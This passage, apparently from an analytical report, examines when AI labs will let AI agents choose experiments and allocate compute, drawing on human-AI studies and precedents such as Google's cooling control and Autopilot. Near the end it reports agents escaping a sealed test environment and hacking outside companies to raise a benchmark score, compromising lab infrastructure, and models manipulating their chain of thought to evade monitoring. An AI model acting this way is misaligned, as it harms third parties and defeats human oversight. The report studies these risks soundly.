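Ethan Mollick, a writer on AI at work, told readers of Big Think that recruiters with high-quality AI did worse than those with none, but by Dell'Acqua's own estimates they did slightly better. Mollick's other example is better evidence of automation bias. Consultants solved a business problem built around misleading data 84% of the time without AI, but only 60% to 70% with a language model. The model was much weaker than today's, and the researchers had picked a problem it was likely to get wrong. The result shows what happens when an AI is confidently wrong, which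 is now rarer but may be harder to spot.

People also tend to miss the errors that matter most. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene when an algorithm's recommendations were least accurate. A team lead who edits an AI's list of experiments might fix small flaws in good proposals but approve the worst one.

Professionals can be poor judges of what AI will do for their own field. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI collected information and human recruiters made every hiring decision, so neither had to correct the other's work. AI-led interviews resulted in 12% more job offers, contrary to what professional recruiters had forecast. More offers don't necessarily mean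 better hires, but the forecasters were wrong about a task they knew well.

### Human and AI together against the better of the two

A meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) covered 74 studies that measured how well people, AI and the two combined did on the same task. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer didn't reliably help.

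This pattern makes sense if people move only part of the way towards advice, as they did in most of the experiments described so far. A small move towards the AI's answer adds some information and does little harm when the person is better, but stopping partway loses much of the AI's advantage when the AI is better.

In AI research, the effect of the same partial adjustment would depend on the choice being made. People still seem to be better than AI at choosing problems, but researchers who make that choice themselves will probably gain from listening to an AI. In small experiments with clear scores, people no longer seem to have that advantage, so a researcher who keeps changing the AI's picks may make them worse.

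Suppose an AI picks ten experiments with an average 30% chance of producing something useful, while a researcher's own picks have a 20% chance. The AI's list would produce three useful results on average. If the researcher replaces two of the AI's picks at random, the expected number falls to 2.8. The replacements improve the list only if the two rejected experiments had an average chance below 20%. So a researcher with worse ideas than the AI can still improve its list, but only if they can identify its weakest entries.

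This is a problem for the gradual handover that the laboratory studies suggest, in which researchers can edit the AI's lists. Editing makes researchers willing to use the lists, but once the AI chooses better than they do, their edits may reduce the benefit to the lab.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, give a more hopeful account of the same 74 studies. They point out that participants typically had a single session of about 30 decisions and no practice. Only ten of the studies told participants, in any condition, whether their answers were right. Most participants therefore had no way to learn when the AI was reliable and when they themselves were.

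Berger and colleagues compared people working with an AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The combination did 0.17 standard deviations worse without feedback and 0.12 better with it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap between the results with and without feedback was wider when the AI also explained its answers. In that case, the combination did 0.31 worse without feedback and 0.30 better with it.

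The evidence for this is tentative. None of the 74 studies compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment, so the ten studies that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. The range for feedback combined with explanations also includes zero. But the effect is plausible, because people find it hard to discount a persuasive explanation if they never learn that it was wrong.

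Researchers who choose small experiments get feedback within days, which is more than most participants in these studies got. They could learn that an AI picks good training data but underestimates noise, and then change its plans only to ask for repeated runs. Frequent model releases would make this harder, because a researcher might need fifty experiments to learn one model's weaknesses and the lab may replace the model soon afterwards. People who choose research problems will get little chance to learn this way.

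### What a lab researcher knows that an agent doesn't

The best argument for overriding an AI is that the expert has information the AI lacks. In the studies where overriding or extra information helped, the algorithm usually had limited information. The radiology AI was given the X-ray but no clinical history, and the college's software had administrative records but no conversations with students. An agent at an AI lab can have much more information if the lab permits it to read the code, every training log, the internal messages and the write-ups of failed projects.

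With that access, the agent would have much of what makes an experienced researcher valuable. A senior researcher may remember that a similar idea failed two years ago, but the failed run is also in the logs. The agent can search every team's logs, while the researcher mostly remembers their own team's work, so in many disagreements the agent will have relevant knowledge that the researcher lacks.

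Logs record the experiments a team ran, but often not why it dropped an idea before running anything. A colleague may have mentioned over lunch that a promising result came from a bug. A manager may know things the logs omit, such as that a data licence is about to expire, a key engineer is leaving, or a shipment of chips will be late. Labs also keep some plans from most of their staff and may keep them from agents for the same reason.

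Facts of this kind justify overriding the AI's choice, but it is more useful to tell the AI about them. Cancelling an experiment because the data licence expires next month corrects only that decision, while an agent that knows about the licence can account for it in every later choice. The AI in the radiology experiment similarly lacked the clinical history, because privacy rules and practical obstacles made it hard to include in training. A lab faces fewer such obstacles to sharing its own plans with an AI.

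A lab could therefore ask researchers why they reject an AI's pick, give the AI their reasons, and let it choose again. Suppose researchers reject 20 picks in a quarter. In five cases they know a relevant fact and save 100 GPU-days each, and in the other fifteen they follow a hunch that wastes 40 GPU-days each. In total, they save 500 GPU-days and waste 600. If the AI takes the five facts into account and disregards the hunches, the lab still saves the 500 GPU-days and avoids wasting the 600.

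Agarwal and colleagues note that experts may report their beliefs strategically if they know that an AI will combine them with its own. A researcher who wants more chips has a reason to exaggerate the promise of a favourite project, and the OpenAI staff who tried to make backroom deals for GPUs would presumably try to persuade an AI as well. An agent can check a claim about a past result against the logs, but not a claim about an unrecorded conversation.

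Researchers also know what they are trying to achieve, which is harder to write down. A team may want a model that is pleasant to work with and use a benchmark only because it has no better measure. A researcher who has used the model can tell when a rising score no longer reflects what the team wants. TasteVal's models seemed to lose much of their advantage without a scoring rule, which suggests that human judgement is most valuable when the team can't define success. Some of the information an agent lacks when selecting problems or allocating compute doesn't exist until someone decides the lab's purpose, so no agent could find it in the records.

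There is some evidence that experts add information when they judge research. Hoffman and colleagues, who warn that their own results may not apply to highly skilled work, cite a study of reviewers who assessed scientific proposals (Li and Agha, 2015). The reviewers' judgements contained information about a proposal's quality that CVs and other quantitative measures did not. But the study only shows that judgement beats counting publications. Beating today's AI would be much harder, because a language model can read the proposal itself and might pick up some of what the reviewers saw.

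The hardest cases are hunches that an expert can't explain. A rule that counts only stated reasons would discard good hunches along with bad ones, and some researchers probably do have intuitions that they can't put into words and that don't show up in the logs. Labs can test whether hunches help by copying the car parts retailer. Whenever a researcher and the AI disagree about a small experiment, the lab would flip a coin to decide whose choice to run. A team with 20 such disagreements a month would have 120 after six months, too few to detect a modest difference. Ten such teams would have 1,200, enough to show whether hunches help overall and perhaps for which kinds of experiment.

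The same test would be slow and expensive for experiments that take 100 GPU-days each. It would hardly work for problem selection, because a lab might have only a few serious disagreements a year.

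## Earlier handovers of experiment choice and computing resources

Machine-learning researchers have had software that could choose some of their experiments for more than a decade, but many kept choosing by hand long after the software became better at it. Google gave software control of data-centre cooling within about two years of first using it for advice, after operators complained about the work of carrying out its recommendations. These cases, along with a few from computer clusters and chemistry laboratories, give a rough idea of how long people wait before letting a good algorithm decide.

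### Researchers who tuned by hand

Before training a model, a researcher chooses its hyperparameters, which are settings such as the number of layers or how far each training step moves the model. Grid search tries every combination of the listed values, so five values for each of four hyperparameters take 625 runs. Random search tries combinations at random, which tends to work better when only a few settings matter. Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to build a statistical model that predicts how well each untried combination will do and how uncertain that prediction is. It then runs a combination that looks either promising or informative, and updates the statistical model with the result. Suppose the statistical model predicts 80% accuracy for one combination, give or take 1 point, and 79% for another, give or take 5. Bayesian optimisation might run the second, which has a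 much better chance of reaching 83%.

Choosing hyperparameters is a narrow kind of experiment selection, and software has been good at it for a long time. In *Practitioner Motives to Select Hyperparameter Optimization Methods* (2022), Hasebrook, Morsbach and colleagues cite evidence from 2012 that Bayesian optimisation often needs fewer runs than grid search, and studies from 2016 onwards in which advanced methods beat hand tuning in particular cases. They knew of no hard evidence that hand tuning does better, though hand tuning is difficult to evaluate because people can't fully explain how they do it.

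Bouthillier and Varoquaux asked authors at two leading conferences, NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020, how they ran their experiments. *Survey of machine learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020* reports that researchers tuned hyperparameters in the vast majority of papers with experiments, but did so by hand in almost half of these. Most of the rest used grid search. So perhaps a quarter of the papers, at most, involved anything more efficient than grid search, eight years after the evidence from 2012. Only 36% of the NeurIPS authors and 49% of the ICLR authors replied, so the exact shares are uncertain.

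These researchers' job was to build learning algorithms, so general unfamiliarity with algorithms can't explain the delay. To find the cause, Hasebrook and colleagues interviewed 20 machine-learning practitioners and surveyed 71, only 31 of whom finished the whole questionnaire. Hand tuning was the most common method in the survey, but most participants had used at least three methods.

Some researchers had good reasons to tune by hand. They wanted to see how each setting affected the model, and they learned more by changing settings themselves than by waiting for a search to finish. One needed the model's output to behave smoothly, which is hard to express as a score.

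Other reasons had little to do with the quality of the result. Two interviewees avoided Bayesian optimisation because they didn't feel they understood it. Two academics used grid search because their readers already knew it, and a less familiar method would have needed explaining in the paper. Several people didn't want to install new software on their cluster. One scientist tuned by hand to avoid arguing with colleagues over computing power.

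Practitioners also trusted their own judgement most when runs needed a lot of compute. Three scientists tuned by hand when compute was scarce because they thought they could predict which settings would work. About half of the survey participants who tuned by hand did so to save compute, but participants generally felt that hand tuning hadn't saved it and that they had more success with Bayesian optimisation. If AI researchers think the same way about larger experiments, they will keep making the choices themselves where a better algorithm would save the most compute.

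All 16 users of automated machine-learning tools interviewed for *Whither AutoML?* (2021) mixed automatic and manual work, for instance by giving the software hints or checking its output. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) said that hand tuning was probably still common in many applications, and that papers often didn't report it. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) still warned that searching for settings by intuition is exhausting, hard to reproduce and liable to exploit chance patterns in the validation data used to compare them.

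Nobody seems to have repeated the 2020 survey for 2025 or 2026, and the frontier labs don't publish how their staff tune models. But agents such as the one in Karpathy's autoresearch now pick hyperparameters as part of editing the training code. An agent removes several obstacles practitioners described. It can install the software itself, give its reasons in ordinary language and take an instruction such as "keep the output smooth". Many researchers who never learned Bayesian optimisation may therefore delegate their tuning to an agent, even when the older method would need fewer runs.

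### Operators who asked to stop approving

In 2016, Google and DeepMind built an AI system that recommended how to run the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Operators vetted each recommendation and carried it out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned from the system, for example to spread the cooling load over more equipment. But they told the developers that following the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar energy savings without carrying them out by hand.

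The resulting system controls the cooling directly. Every five minutes it reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different actions would affect energy use, and picks the actions that use the least energy within its safety limits. An operator who took two minutes to check and carry out each of its 288 daily decisions would need more than nine hours a day. At that pace, requiring people to approve every decision either slows the AI down or becomes a formality.

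Google added eight safeguards. The AI discards low-confidence actions and checks the rest against limits the operators wrote. A local control system checks them again. Software monitors the plant continuously and gradually moves it to a neutral state if the AI breaks a limit. The plant stays in constant contact with the cloud-based AI, and conventional rules can take over at any moment. Operators can override any action or switch the AI off.

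The automatic checks tested whether an action was safe, and nobody had to judge whether it was the best way to save energy. This was therefore a handover to the degree where the AI decides and a person can veto. The operators kept the right to set the boundaries, which took far less time than reviewing actions would have.

When the AI first took control, it improved energy efficiency by about 12% over the period before. Nine months later the improvement was around 30%, and the training data had grown from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. These are Google's own figures, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Still, Google gave the AI control while it was much less effective than it later became. Google could do this because it had restricted the AI to a narrow range of actions, which reduced the energy savings. The published performance record starts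 in September 2017, so Google probably moved from AI advice to AI control in less than two years.

### Persuading engineers to give up their limits

Google's engineers needed more persuading to let software manage their own computing jobs. Each job has a limit on the memory and processing power it can use. Engineers tend to ask for much more than they need because a job that goes over its memory limit may crash. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes software that sets the limits from a job's past use.

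Jobs with hand-set limits left 46% of their reserved resources idle, compared with 23% under Autopilot. At those rates, a job that uses 54 machines' worth of memory would reserve 100 machines with a hand-set limit and about 70 under Autopilot. Autopilot also reduced the number of jobs severely affected by memory failures by a factor of ten. Engineers chose whether to use it, so easier jobs might have ended up on Autopilot. But among jobs that switched, the number of days with such failures, added up across jobs, fell from 348 in the month before the switch to 48 afterwards, which self-selection can't easily explain.

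Google already charged teams for the resources they reserved rather than those they used, but this had only a limited effect. Letting people watch the algorithm before they relied on it seems to have helped. The developers tested each new version on old data, then ran it alongside the live system and recorded what it would have done. They then tried it on a small fraction of users, and finally introduced it one cluster at a time. The dashboard engineers used to monitor their jobs showed Autopilot's proposed limits even for jobs Autopilot didn't control.

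Once the developers trusted these tests, they made Autopilot the default for new jobs and for small existing ones (up to about ten machines). Owners were notified and could opt out, and there was practically no backlash. Teams could also plug in their own algorithms for setting limits. Within three months, these algorithms managed 13% of the resources in Google's fleet, which suggests that engineers at work also like algorithms they can modify. By 2020, jobs on Autopilot accounted for more than 48% of the fleet's resource use.

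Tedium mattered here too, and the engineers' limits were poor partly because nobody wanted to spend the time keeping them up to date. Rzadca and colleagues assume that changing a limit by hand takes half an hour. In a sample of 10,000 hand-managed jobs, engineers made only 334 changes in a month, which at that rate is about a month of one person's work. Autopilot changes limits a few hundred times as often per job.

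The algorithm's errors were still easy to notice. One team blamed Autopilot for a memory problem, then discovered weeks later that the cause was a bug in its own code, which the old, generous limits had hidden. An AI lab could easily make a similar mistake, since an experiment may fail because of the idea or because of the code that tested it.

Autopilot sets the computing resources each job gets, but it doesn't determine whether the job is worth running, which is the difficult question when a lab divides compute among teams. It is a better precedent for estimating, after that division, how many chips each approved experiment needs.

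### A scheduling rule that engineers could read

Another of Google's handovers concerned which machine should run each job. A bad match can use up all of a machine's memory, leaving most of its processors idle and unavailable to other jobs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced an agent that looks for better algorithms. The agent has language models write programs, scores the programs automatically and bases new attempts on the best ones. For Google's machines, the agent produced a short ranking rule.

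Let c be the processing power the job needs divided by what is free on the machine, and m the same ratio for memory. The score is:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The machine with the highest score gets the job. The sum of the last two terms is smallest when c and m are equal, so the rule favours machines where the job would take similar shares of the free processors and memory. Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 GB of memory. On a machine with 8 processors and 32 GB free, both ratios are 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with 16 processors and 16 GB free, the ratios are 0.25 and 1, and the score is −5.5. The job would leave the second machine with 12 free processors but no free memory.

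Google could have used deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network to make these choices by trial and error. It preferred AlphaEvolve partly because the resulting rule performed better and partly because engineers could read it. An engineer can work out in a few minutes how the rule will treat an unusual job, and can find and change the responsible term if something goes wrong. A neural network might hold millions of numbers, and an engineer couldn't explain a particular choice by looking at any one of them. Google DeepMind says that among the advantages of readable code are that it is easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy.

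The rule was also safe to try. It only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found able to run the job, so a bad rule would waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine that can't run it. Engineers tested it in a simulator on past workloads before introducing it across the fleet. By May 2025 it had been in use for over a year, recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute.

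People did judge this AI's choice on its merits. They approved a rule once, and the rule then made an enormous number of placements without them. Engineers have more control over this rule than they would over an agent that made each placement by its own judgement, because the rule's text fully determines what the rule does.

Readability isn't always necessary, though. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), chief scientist Jeff Dean says the agent designed a circuit for Google's next AI chips that was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that the company built it into the silicon. Engineers could accept a strange circuit because they can verify that it computes the right answer. Research decisions usually can't be checked this way, so a lab would have more reason to want a rule it understands.

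### Laboratories where software picks the next experiment

In a self-driving laboratory, an algorithm chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the algorithm uses the result to choose the next one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that mistakes can do more harm here than in software, because a wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or put people in danger.

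Chemists have had good evidence since about 2021 that an algorithm can choose at least some experiments as well as they can. That year, Abigail Doyle's research group released a Bayesian optimisation program for chemical reactions and tested it against 50 expert chemists in a game. According to *Synergizing chemical and AI communities for advancing laboratories of the future* (2025), players picked five experiments per "workday" and had 20 workdays to get the highest yield from a reaction, and the program also played 50 times. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) reports that the program was more consistent than the experts and needed fewer experiments on average.

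Adoption in industry lagged behind. *BoFire* (2024) reports that industrial chemists still optimised reactions mostly by intuition, trial and error, and expensive models of the underlying mechanism. BoFire is a software package for Bayesian optimisation, so its developers have an interest in saying that chemists need one. But they also mention that a separate tool is hard to fit into an existing workflow, a practical obstacle that held back machine-learning researchers too.

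When laboratories let software choose experiments, people can still change what it searches without picking the experiments themselves. *Adaptive AI decision interface for autonomous electronic material discovery* (Dai, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for better electronic polymers using Polybot, a self-driving laboratory at Argonne National Laboratory. An AI adviser monitored progress and analysed the data, and the researchers responded by changing the algorithm's statistical model and widening its search. In 64 trials, the laboratory raised the material's main performance measure by 150% compared with spin-coating, a common way of making polymer films. This comparison doesn't show how much the researchers' changes contributed, because it doesn't include results from the algorithm working alone. In UChicago News' *‘AI advisor’ helps scientists steer autonomous labs*, Chan describes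 the interaction as mostly one-way, with the adviser supplying information and people taking "optional actions".

In another laboratory's search for a catalyst to make propylene, chemists could inspect the algorithm's model and edit it directly to reflect what they knew. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) credits this approach with finding a record-performing catalyst in 5 weeks, instead of an estimated 60 for conventional work without the robots. That comparison can't separate the value of the chemists' edits from the value of automation. Still, changing the model or the search may be more useful than replacing an algorithm's individual picks, since such replacements often made the results worse in studies of other professions.

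In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) tried giving a language-model agent a budget instead of requiring approval at each step. They write that moving from analysing one result to choosing the next experiment currently needs a human every time. In their system, a researcher approves the goal, the method, the samples and the maximum number of measurements once. The agent then works within those limits, and the researcher can stop it at any time. They tested the system on a plate of 28 small reactions, most of them attempts to make an organic dye with different chemicals. The longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted almost eight and a half hours, during which the agent submitted 13 samples for measurement and analysed 16 results.

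But the researcher didn't let the agent decide which samples to skip. About 20 minutes after approving a limit of 20 measurements, the researcher asked the agent to measure every sample and raised the limit to 30. The system had no procedure for amending approved limits, so the change went into the campaign's records without going through the approval process. The agent still chose the order of the measurements and which ones to repeat.

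Because every sample had been measured, Liu and colleagues could replay the data to see what the agent would have done on a smaller budget. It reached the best reaction at about its seventh measurement, compared with 14.5 on average for a random order, and found it in every replay that allowed at least eight. The researcher's caution therefore led to some extra measurements, but it produced the evidence that would justify less caution next time. An AI lab could run the same test on very small experiments, but for the team with forty candidate experiments of 100 GPU-days each, running all of them would use up four months of its compute.

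Some laboratories are moving people further from the choice of experiments. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) describes a remote-control system built so that people can step in when a robot fails. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a laboratory that configures its own equipment once a researcher has specified the goal. In both cases, people would mainly handle breakdowns and set objectives. Both projects are demonstrations, however, and most working chemists don't yet have anything like them.

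### How long people waited

| Decision | When the algorithm matched people | When it was allowed to decide | What unlocked the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters | In some published cases, by 2016 | Whenever a researcher chose; almost half of papers that tuned still did so by hand around 2020 | No single change; agents now remove much of the setup work |
| Data-centre cooling | Useful advice from 2016 | By 2018, perhaps as early as 2017 | Tedium of carrying out advice, fast feedback, an immediate way back |
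| Limits on computing jobs | Before 2020, exact date unclear | For nearly half of Google's resource use by 2020 | Visible trial runs, an opt-out default, tedium |
| Which machine runs a job | Before introduction, in simulation | By spring 2024 | A readable rule, a good simulator, harmless errors |
| Chemical reaction conditions | 2021, in a benchmark game | At once in some self-driving laboratories; still uncommon in industry in 2024 | Robots, limits agreed in advance, a stop button |

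The delay ranged from almost nothing to many years, and the dates are too rough for an average to mean much. Companies rarely publish accounts of algorithms their staff refused to use, so the sample is biased towards success and typical delays are probably longer than Google's.

Part of the difference is that Google could measure the savings across its data centres and change a default for thousands of engineers at once, while hyperparameter search spread one researcher at a time. Each researcher had to learn a new tool to save compute that often belonged to someone else. An AI lab could build AI-chosen experiments into the software that everyone uses, as Google did with Autopilot, but it also employs researchers who are used to choosing for themselves and are hard to replace. If the lab leaves adoption to them, hyperparameter search is the more relevant precedent, although the cost of compute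 now gives managers much more reason to interfere.

Small experiments meet most of the conditions that helped in these cases. Results arrive within hours or days, a researcher can cancel a bad run, and agents can propose so many experiments that approving each one becomes as tiresome as carrying out cooling advice. But there is no readable rule for how an agent picks experiments. It can explain a choice, but the explanation may omit what determined it, whereas the scheduling formula is complete. For small experiments, a record of good results may be an adequate substitute for a readable rule. Larger experiments are only partly reversible, since cancelling a run doesn't return the compute it has used.

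Compute allocation meets fewer of the conditions. Reviewing 300 projects every month or two is laborious, and leaders can change the shares at the next review, though a team that has lost its chips may have lost people and momentum by then. Feedback is slow. A readable rule looks more feasible here than for experiment selection. For example, an AI could write a rule that takes chips away from any run whose score hasn't improved for five days, and leaders could read it, argue about it and approve it once. It would be harder to test than Google's scheduling rule, because a simulator can calculate where a job would have fitted but not what a cancelled project would have discovered.

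Problem selection meets almost none of these conditions. Results take years, a lab can't recover the time it spent on the wrong problem, and nobody has written down a rule for recognising a good problem. The work doesn't become tedious either, because leaders make only a few such choices a year and many enjoy making them.

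## What would make a lab hand over, and when forecasters expect it

A researcher may go on choosing experiments by hand simply because they like doing it. A lab also pays for the chips, competes with other labs and answers for accidents, so its reasons for handing over a decision are partly different. As a rough rule, it will hand over a class of decisions when

gain from better choices + staff time saved > expected loss from bad or misaligned choices + value of control

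A misaligned choice is one that serves a goal the lab doesn't share, such as getting a high score by cheating. The value of control is what the lab would give up to keep people making the choices even if the AI chose equally well. Nobody outside the labs has real figures for all four terms, but rough estimates give some idea of which matter most.

### The rule in numbers

The gain is the easiest term to estimate, at least for small experiments. Claude Opus 5.5's compute multiplier on TasteVal was 2.3, so the model needed 1/2.3, or 43%, of the compute that the best expert needed for the same result. A lab that leaves these choices to its experts therefore wastes 57% of its experimental compute compared with letting the AI choose.

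Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, gave a very rough breakdown of OpenAI's compute in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He estimated that half went to experiments, a quarter to serving customers and a quarter to large training runs. If that is still about right, 57% of the experimental compute would be about 28% of the company's total compute.

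These figures assume that all of a lab's experiments are as small and clearly scored as TasteVal's, and that time saved can be counted as chips saved. They also come from comparing the AI with experts who had no AI advice.

If unclear goals halved the multiplier to 1.15, as they roughly did for an older model in TasteVal, the waste from human choice would fall to 13%. Uncertainty about the multiplier matters as much, because its confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, which means waste of 13% to 77%. If the goal were unclear and the multiplier were also at the low end of that interval, the AI would need more compute than the expert.

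But even a small saving could be enough to make a lab hand over research direction. If only a tenth of experimental compute goes to small tests with clear scores, a multiplier of 2.3 on those tests would save about 3% of the lab's total compute. Google deployed AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule across its whole fleet to recover 0.7% of its compute.

For the other terms, suppose that choosing experiments for the team with 1,000 GPU-days a month takes 20 hours of staff time a month, and that an hour costs the lab as much as five GPU-days. Suppose also that the lab's leaders would give up 15% of the team's compute to keep choosing the experiments, which is the top of the range that people gave up for control in the quiz experiment.

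| GPU-days a month | Multiplier of 2.3 | Multiplier of 1.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute saved by better choices | 565 | 130 |
| Staff time saved | 100 | 100 |
| Value of control | −150 | −150 |
| Largest expected loss at which handover still pays | 515 | 80 |

The multiplier already accounts for failed experiments, so the expected loss should include only harm that a benchmark doesn't measure. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke out of a sealed test environment onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, Modal Labs and possibly others to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI then went two weeks without running reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, on the latest models it planned to release.

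Suppose a lab has 100 teams like the one above, and an agent's misbehaviour stops all of them for half a month and loses the lab 50,000 GPU-days. With a multiplier of 2.3, letting AI choose one team's experiments would benefit the lab overall only if that team's agents caused such a stoppage less often than about once every eight years. With a multiplier of 1.15, the limit would be about once every 50 years.

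The team would lose only 500 GPU-days in each stoppage, so with the higher multiplier it would gain more than it lost even if it caused a lab-wide stoppage every two months. A lab that lets each team decide will therefore tend to hand over too early. The lab as a whole has a similar bias, because the damage to companies like Hugging Face doesn't appear in its compute budget.

Losses can also build up if an AI helps decide how to train its successor. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives the example of an alignment technique that is 99.9% accurate. If each generation of models builds the next, the accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500. This assumes nobody corrects errors along the way, and correcting errors is one of the main reasons to keep people involved.

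### Whether rivals force the step

Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026) that as AI systems improve, avoiding deference to them on more and more decisions becomes "increasingly uncompetitive and infeasible". He uses "full deference" to mean that AI does nearly all the work of building its successors and also makes the strategic decisions. He expects labs to defer on some kinds of task well before they defer fully. For example, people might keep making the strategic decisions until they could trust a later AI with them.

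Part of his reasoning is that AI systems about as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times faster than people. At that speed, an AI that waited a day for someone's approval would lose a month of thinking time.

This matters less for large experiments, because thinking faster doesn't make a training run finish sooner. If an experiment takes five days on 20 chips, a one-day wait for approval adds 20% to the total time, and wastes almost no chip time if the chips have other work in the meantime. Pressure to stop asking people for approval should therefore be greatest for experiments that take minutes or hours.

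The disadvantage of relying on people may also grow quickly. If the multiplier kept doubling every three months, as it has on TasteVal since December 2025, it would reach 9.2 after another six months. A lab that still relied on its experts for small experiments would then need about nine times as much compute for that work as a rival that had handed it to AI. Few executives would accept that to keep control, although they might doubt that a benchmark result applies to their own work.

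Jakub Pachocki, who ranks OpenAI's projects together with Mark Chen, describes similar pressure in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He says OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, because the company believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". That goal commits OpenAI to automating research, but not to giving up the choice of what to research.

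Axios compared the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone might be safer if all slowed down but any lab that slows alone loses. The same reasoning can apply to handover. Suppose two labs each get a payoff of 3 if both keep people in charge and 2 if both hand over. If only one hands over, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Whatever its rival does, each lab does better by handing over, so both hand over and get 2.

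That result depends on the payoff of 4 for handing over alone. If accidents and bad choices would reduce it to 2.5, neither lab has a reason to go first, and each will keep people in charge as long as it is confident that the other is doing so too. Whether rivalry forces labs to hand over therefore depends on how well AI chooses research directions, who bears the harm from its mistakes, and whether labs can check on each other.

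Labs may also overestimate how much their rivals intend to hand over. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), a professor from China said that Chinese AI companies were "very application oriented" and mostly wanted to make money. This is one person's impression from 2025, and US labs and officials still fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. But if a lab hands over because it wrongly expects a rival to do so, it could start the race it was afraid of losing.

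### What could hold a lab back

Accountability is one reason for labs to wait. If an AI uses a year of compute on a dead end, the board will want to know who allowed it, and "the model recommended it" is a weak defence for an executive whose job was to choose. The people involved have had little practice at such decisions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's research agenda includes the question of how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capabilities driven by AI research. The exercise would test how lab leaders, boards and governments make decisions.

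Leaders have also said publicly that they mean to keep some choices for people. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that "deciding what is worth doing" will be a key long-term role for people, and that automating everything would be both unfulfilling and dangerous. Altman is OpenAI's chief executive, so this is the view of people who could approve a handover. However, they were writing for the public, and a company can formally leave decisions to its staff while following an AI's ranking almost every time.

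Internal politics could delay a handover of compute allocation in particular. Greenblatt speculated that once AI could automate research, a lab might use a fifth of its compute to run its AI workers, three fifths for their experiments and a fifth for training, leaving almost nothing for customers. Executives responsible for revenue would resist an AI that recommended this split, with good reason if the company needed the income to buy more chips. But politics could also speed up a handover at some labs, because leaders tired of arguing about GPUs might welcome being able to blame an AI's ranking of projects for unpopular refusals.

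Incidents have had a more visible effect. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with many more restrictions. Some work resumed under stronger controls and some remained paused. In terms of the rule, OpenAI raised its estimate of the expected loss and withdrew permission for a while.

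But the company kept its goal of an automated researcher, and its spending on agents rose steeply between August and October. One serious incident seems to have changed the conditions under which agents work but returned little of the work to people. A worse incident, or one that led to new laws, could have a longer effect.

Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns, and not just pauses after accidents, will become common until the labs share safety standards. He wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce those standards.

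OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Pachocki says this is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they can do more without writing anything down. Better models increase the gain from handover, but if they are also harder to monitor, the expected loss grows too, and the date of a handover depends on which grows faster.

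Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, noticed a tension in Pachocki's position. Pachocki wants development to slow down until it is safe, but his best argument for training smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against dangerous AI. OpenAI published his essay on the same day as its report of faster research, so his call for a slowdown is better evidence of what its chief scientist wants than of what the company will do.

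Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published in July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

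The signatories included Pachocki, Chen and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, both companies endorsed the statement within a day. The people with the power to refuse a handover were saying that they might want to slow down but couldn't do so alone. This supports Greenblatt's view of how labs behave without an agreement. It also suggests that labs would accept a verifiable agreement if governments could make one.

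A slowdown wouldn't necessarily keep people in charge of research, though. If an agreement limited the compute a lab could use for experiments, each experiment would become more valuable, and so would an AI that chose them well. A lab could comply while handing more of its choices to AI. Only a limit on automation itself would prevent that, and inspectors would find it harder to check than the number of chips.

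### Handover by drift

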